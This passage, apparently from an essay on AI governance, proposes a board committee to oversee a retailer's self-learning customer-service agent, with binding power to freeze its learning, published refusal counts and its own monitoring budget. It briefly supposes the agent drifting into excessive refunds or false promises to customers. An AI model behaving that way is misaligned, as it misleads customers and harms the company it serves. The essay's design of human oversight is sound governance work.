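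The retailer probably doesn't need a foundation like OpenAI's. A committee of its own board can give managers orders, which outside advisers can't, and would help the directors meet their duty of oversight under the Caremark cases. The retailer could still invite outside advisers to the committee's meetings. Their contracts should let them publish a disagreement without resigning, so that they can remain as critics when the company ignores their advice.

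Members need to be independent enough to reject a proposal and knowledgeable enough to understand it. A committee of only outside directors may not notice that a refund policy makes no sense in practice, while one of only the agent's managers will notice but may be influenced by their bonuses. The retailer could give the votes to directors with no stake in the agent's sales and have experienced service staff attend every meeting without a vote. Only the full board should be able to remove a member, and it should have to record its reasons.

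The hardest choice is whether the committee's decisions should bind the company. Recommendations are often enough for clinical trial committees because regulators and medical journals will later examine the trial. No similar outsiders will examine a slow rise in refunds or false promises at the retailer, so its committee needs the power to stop the agent's learning. Managers will reasonably worry that a cautious committee could block useful updates for months. They could appeal in writing to the full board. During the appeal, the learning would stay frozen and the last approved version would keep serving customers.

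The committee should also record its disagreements. If it makes 40 decisions in two years and never refuses a request from management, the team it supervises may have been excellent, or the members may have approved whatever came before them. Publishing the number of requests, refusals and appeals would let outsiders ask which it was, without revealing the reward signal or any customer's data. OpenAI could probably publish these numbers for its committee too.

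The other choices will have little effect if the committee lacks resources. Monitoring can be expensive. OpenAI, for example, estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model use it monitors. The retailer's committee should have its own budget for monitoring and for an analyst who reports to the chair. The analyst should be able to query the update log and run the baseline comparison without the agent team's permission. At Axon, the experts depended on the company to show them its plans, and at Microsoft the safety board reportedly learned of a test from complaints about the product.
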